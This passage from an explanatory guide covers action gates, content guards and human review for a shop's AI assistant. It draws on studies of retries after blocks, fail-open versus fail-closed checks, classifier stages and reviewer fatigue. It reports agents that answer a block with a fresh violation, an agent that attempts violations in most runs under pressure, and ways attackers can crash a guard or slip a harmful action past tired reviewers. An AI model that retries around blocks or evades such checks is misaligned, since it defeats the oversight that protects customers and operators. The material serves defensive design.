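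The formula assumes that *v*, *a* and *b* stay the same on every attempt and that earlier blocks don't affect later outcomes. An average *v* can therefore be misleading. Suppose 95% of complaints never lead the assistant to reveal personal data, and the other 5% lead it to do so in 90% of replies. The average *v* is 4.5%. If every complaint had that rate, unlimited retries would raise the share of customers who receive a violation from 0.9% to 1.0%. With this mixture, the share rises to 3.3%, because the complaints that the guard blocks several times in a row are mostly the risky ones.

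Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same effect in programming. They had models write programs until one passed a limited set of tests, then checked it with a more thorough set. Among the programs that passed the limited tests, the share that were wrong rose with the number of attempts, because models solved the easy problems early and the hard ones remained. When a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama models in the comparison, even if computing was free. When the harm was great enough, it was best not to try at all. Newer models would do better on these problems, but retrying still can't remove the errors that a test misses.

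A block is also evidence about the agent's next attempt. Ray calculates an example in which 40% of first proposals look risky to the judge, and 80% of those are violations. Of the 60% that look safe, 20% are violations. If the gate blocks the first proposal, the agent makes a second one, which always looks safe. The second proposal is a violation 60% of the time if the first looked risky, and 2% of the time if the first looked safe.

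A gate that blocks only risky-looking proposals lets a violation through in 36% of tasks, and two-thirds of those violations are second attempts. Reducing the 36% to 5% requires blocking an average of 0.55 permitted proposals per task if the gate keeps the first attempt's score, or 0.86 if it uses only the current score and the attempt number. The shop could therefore use a stricter threshold for any retry that follows a suspected violation.

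### How agents respond to a block

An agent that learns of a block can change its plan, so its next attempt isn't independent of the blocked one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a setting for a coding agent in which a classifier approves or blocks actions in place of the user. The agent receives each denial as a tool result, with an instruction to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software asks the user. If no user is present, it ends the process. A false block therefore usually leads to one more attempt rather than the loss of the whole task.

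Some agents don't recover after a failed check. In one of Reddy and colleagues' airline tasks, the agent kept triggering the same gate and failed all five trials. They acknowledge that the reasons returned with each block may explain part of the improvement they measured.

The stricter of the two gates that Ray tested on a running agent cut successful attacks from 45 to 4 in 949 runs, but it blocked 78% of calls and the agent completed fewer tasks. The results varied between types of task:

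| Tasks | Runs | Successful attacks, without and with the gate | Calls blocked | Tasks completed, without and with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 144 | 12 and 0 | 91% | 38.2% and 37.5% |
| Slack messages | 105 | 25 and 3 | 60% | 21.9% and 16.2% |
| Travel | 140 | 8 and 1 | 62% | 10.7% and 6.4% |
| Office work | 560 | 0 and 0 | 85% | 26.4% and 16.3% |

No attack succeeded in the office tasks even without the gate, so the gate only prevented useful work there. These tasks made up more than half of the runs and accounted for most of the overall loss.

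Ray then repeated the other 389 runs and compared them one by one. In 34 of them the attack succeeded only without the gate, and in 5 only with it. For a lighter gate, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray concludes that a block can steer an agent into an attack it would otherwise have avoided. But even without a gate, successful attacks on these same tasks fell from 45 to 38 between the two experiments, so at least seven outcomes changed for other reasons. The five attacks that succeeded only with the stricter gate could be chance. Comparing two sets of runs without a gate would show how much of the difference to expect from chance.

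Ray's underlying argument doesn't depend on those five cases. Two agents that behave identically without a gate may respond differently to a block, with one stopping and the other trying a new violation. Tests run without the gate won't show this difference, so the shop has to test its assistant with the gate running and count completed tasks as well as violations.

### When the check itself can't run

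When a check crashes, loses its connection or takes too long, a *fail-closed* system blocks the output and a *fail-open* system lets it through. Mondl and colleagues chose to fail closed, so an error in their policy engine stops the agent's actions. Reddy and colleagues chose to fail open so that bugs in their gates wouldn't cause false blocks. If a gate crashed, the software recorded the error and allowed the call. Failing open is reasonable in an experiment, but in the shop it would let anyone who found an input that crashed the gate get past the refund cap.

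Microsoft's content filter also fails open. If it is down or too slow, the reply arrives unfiltered with an ordinary success code, and the only sign of the failure is an error message in the filter's results. The application has to check for that message and decide whether to show the reply.

Failing closed reduces availability. Suppose the shop's assistant and its guard each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently. The assistant alone would be unavailable for about 9 hours a year. With a fail-closed guard, customers would go without normal replies for about 17.5 hours, and each additional check of the same reliability would add almost 9 more.

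At 10,000 replies a day, if the guard failed open instead, about 3,650 replies a year would go out unchecked. If one reply in 1,000 contains a violation, three or four of those unchecked replies would contain one. A guard with a 10% miss rate already lets through 365 violations a year, so failing open makes little difference with ordinary customers. It matters much more if an attacker can cause the failure, perhaps by sending a message so long that the guard times out.

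The refund gate should fail closed, because it normally lets no violations through, and failing open during even a short outage would end that guarantee. Failing closed does little harm, since refunds can wait in a queue until the gate works again. For replies, the shop can send the fixed message.

A judge may also return an answer the software can't read. Ray scored such answers as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Under that rule, a gate with a threshold of 0.5 blocks the action and one with a threshold of 0.7 allows it, so the threshold also determines whether the gate fails open or closed.

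### The order of checks

If an output must pass every check, the order of the checks affects the cost, the delay and the reason the model receives for a block, but not which outputs get through. The cheapest checks should generally run first. The shop could validate the refund record, then apply the cap and closure rules, and run a judge only on the text that remains. Reddy and colleagues similarly ran their gates in sequence and stopped at the first rejection.

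If the gate adds a refund to the day's running total and a later check blocks the payment, Reyes loses part of the allowance without receiving any money. The gate can instead reserve the amount and release it if the payment doesn't go ahead.

The order of checks matters more when passing one check lets an output skip another. In Claude Code's auto mode, tools that only read files and edits inside the project folder both skip the classifier. Users can add exceptions, but Anthropic suspends very broad ones, such as permission to run any Python program, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier too.

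The classifier works in two stages. A fast model first gives a yes-or-no verdict and leans toward blocking. If it flags an action, the model examines the action again and reasons before deciding. On 10,000 real tool calls, the second stage reduced the false-block rate from 8.5% to 0.4%. The second stage can only release actions that the first stage flagged, so it also raised the miss rate, from 6.6% to 17% on a small set of 52 actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions.

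### What to record

A log of completed actions omits the violations that a gate prevented. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026), Llama 3.1 attempted a violation in 82% of runs under one kind of pressure, but only 41% of runs had a harmful effect because external controls stopped the rest. An operator who counted only harmful effects would underestimate by half how often the agent attempts a violation. That matters if a control fails or the agent finds a way around it.

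For each decision, the shop should record:

- the proposed output or call, and the facts the check used
- the verdict, with the version of the rule or the judge's score and threshold
- whether the check ran at all
- what happened next, such as a retry, a fixed reply or a person's decision

The shop can also use these records to find bad rules. Reddy and colleagues identified their least accurate gate by comparing each block with a correct solution to the task. The shop has no list of correct solutions, but a person could review a sample of the blocks for each rule. The reviewer should also read a sample of the replies that passed, because the log of blocks doesn't include bad replies that the guard missed. The shop has to restrict access to the log because it will contain the personal data that the privacy rule protects.

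### What people catch when they review many alerts

Sending uncertain cases to a person can be less safe than it seems, because a reviewer who can release blocked replies can also release violations that the guard caught. In the earlier example, the guard blocked 900 violations and 9,990 permitted replies out of a million. If reviewers recognized only half of those violations, they would send the other 450 to customers.

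Reviewers may do worse when most alerts are harmless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected an agent's commands. Partway through each session, the software replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, while a classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

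The comparison probably makes the classifier look better than it is. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, and Anthropic was making the case for its own product. The study also didn't compare how often the testers and the classifier rejected harmless commands. Still, the decline within sessions is hard to dismiss, and Anthropic's users approve 97% of such requests in real work. But they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, which may mean people pay more attention to a few larger decisions, or just that plans more often need changes.

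Field data show a smaller shift over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half, and comments per review fell by 22% from the first tenth to the last. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient. However, the agents' code may have improved, and the researchers had no direct measure of its quality.

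Requests for approval are also often uninformative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users let the agent proceed without asking, and in 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A reviewer at the shop should see "Pay $900 to Dana Reyes for a $60 lamp" rather than a JSON record.

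Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who gets tired. In one version, the reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 cases, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further case, down to a minimum of 20%. When the guard referred all of its 125 test actions to this reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it referred only the riskiest 64% of actions. An attacker could exploit the fatigue by hiding one harmful action among many harmless ones. With 50 harmless actions and a guard that referred most of them, the attack succeeded 40% of the time. These results depend on the assumed pattern of fatigue, which Turan did not measure in people, so the shop can't use them to work out how many cases its own staff can handle.

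According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft argues that agents should refer only uncertain or high-impact actions to people. Amazon's agent service lets a person either approve an action as it stands or take control and change its details, such as the amount of a refund. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests rotating reviewers between tasks, excluding anyone who benefits from an approval, and monitoring for careless approvals. The shop could check for these by occasionally adding known violations to the queue, with the payment disabled, and counting how many its reviewers catch.
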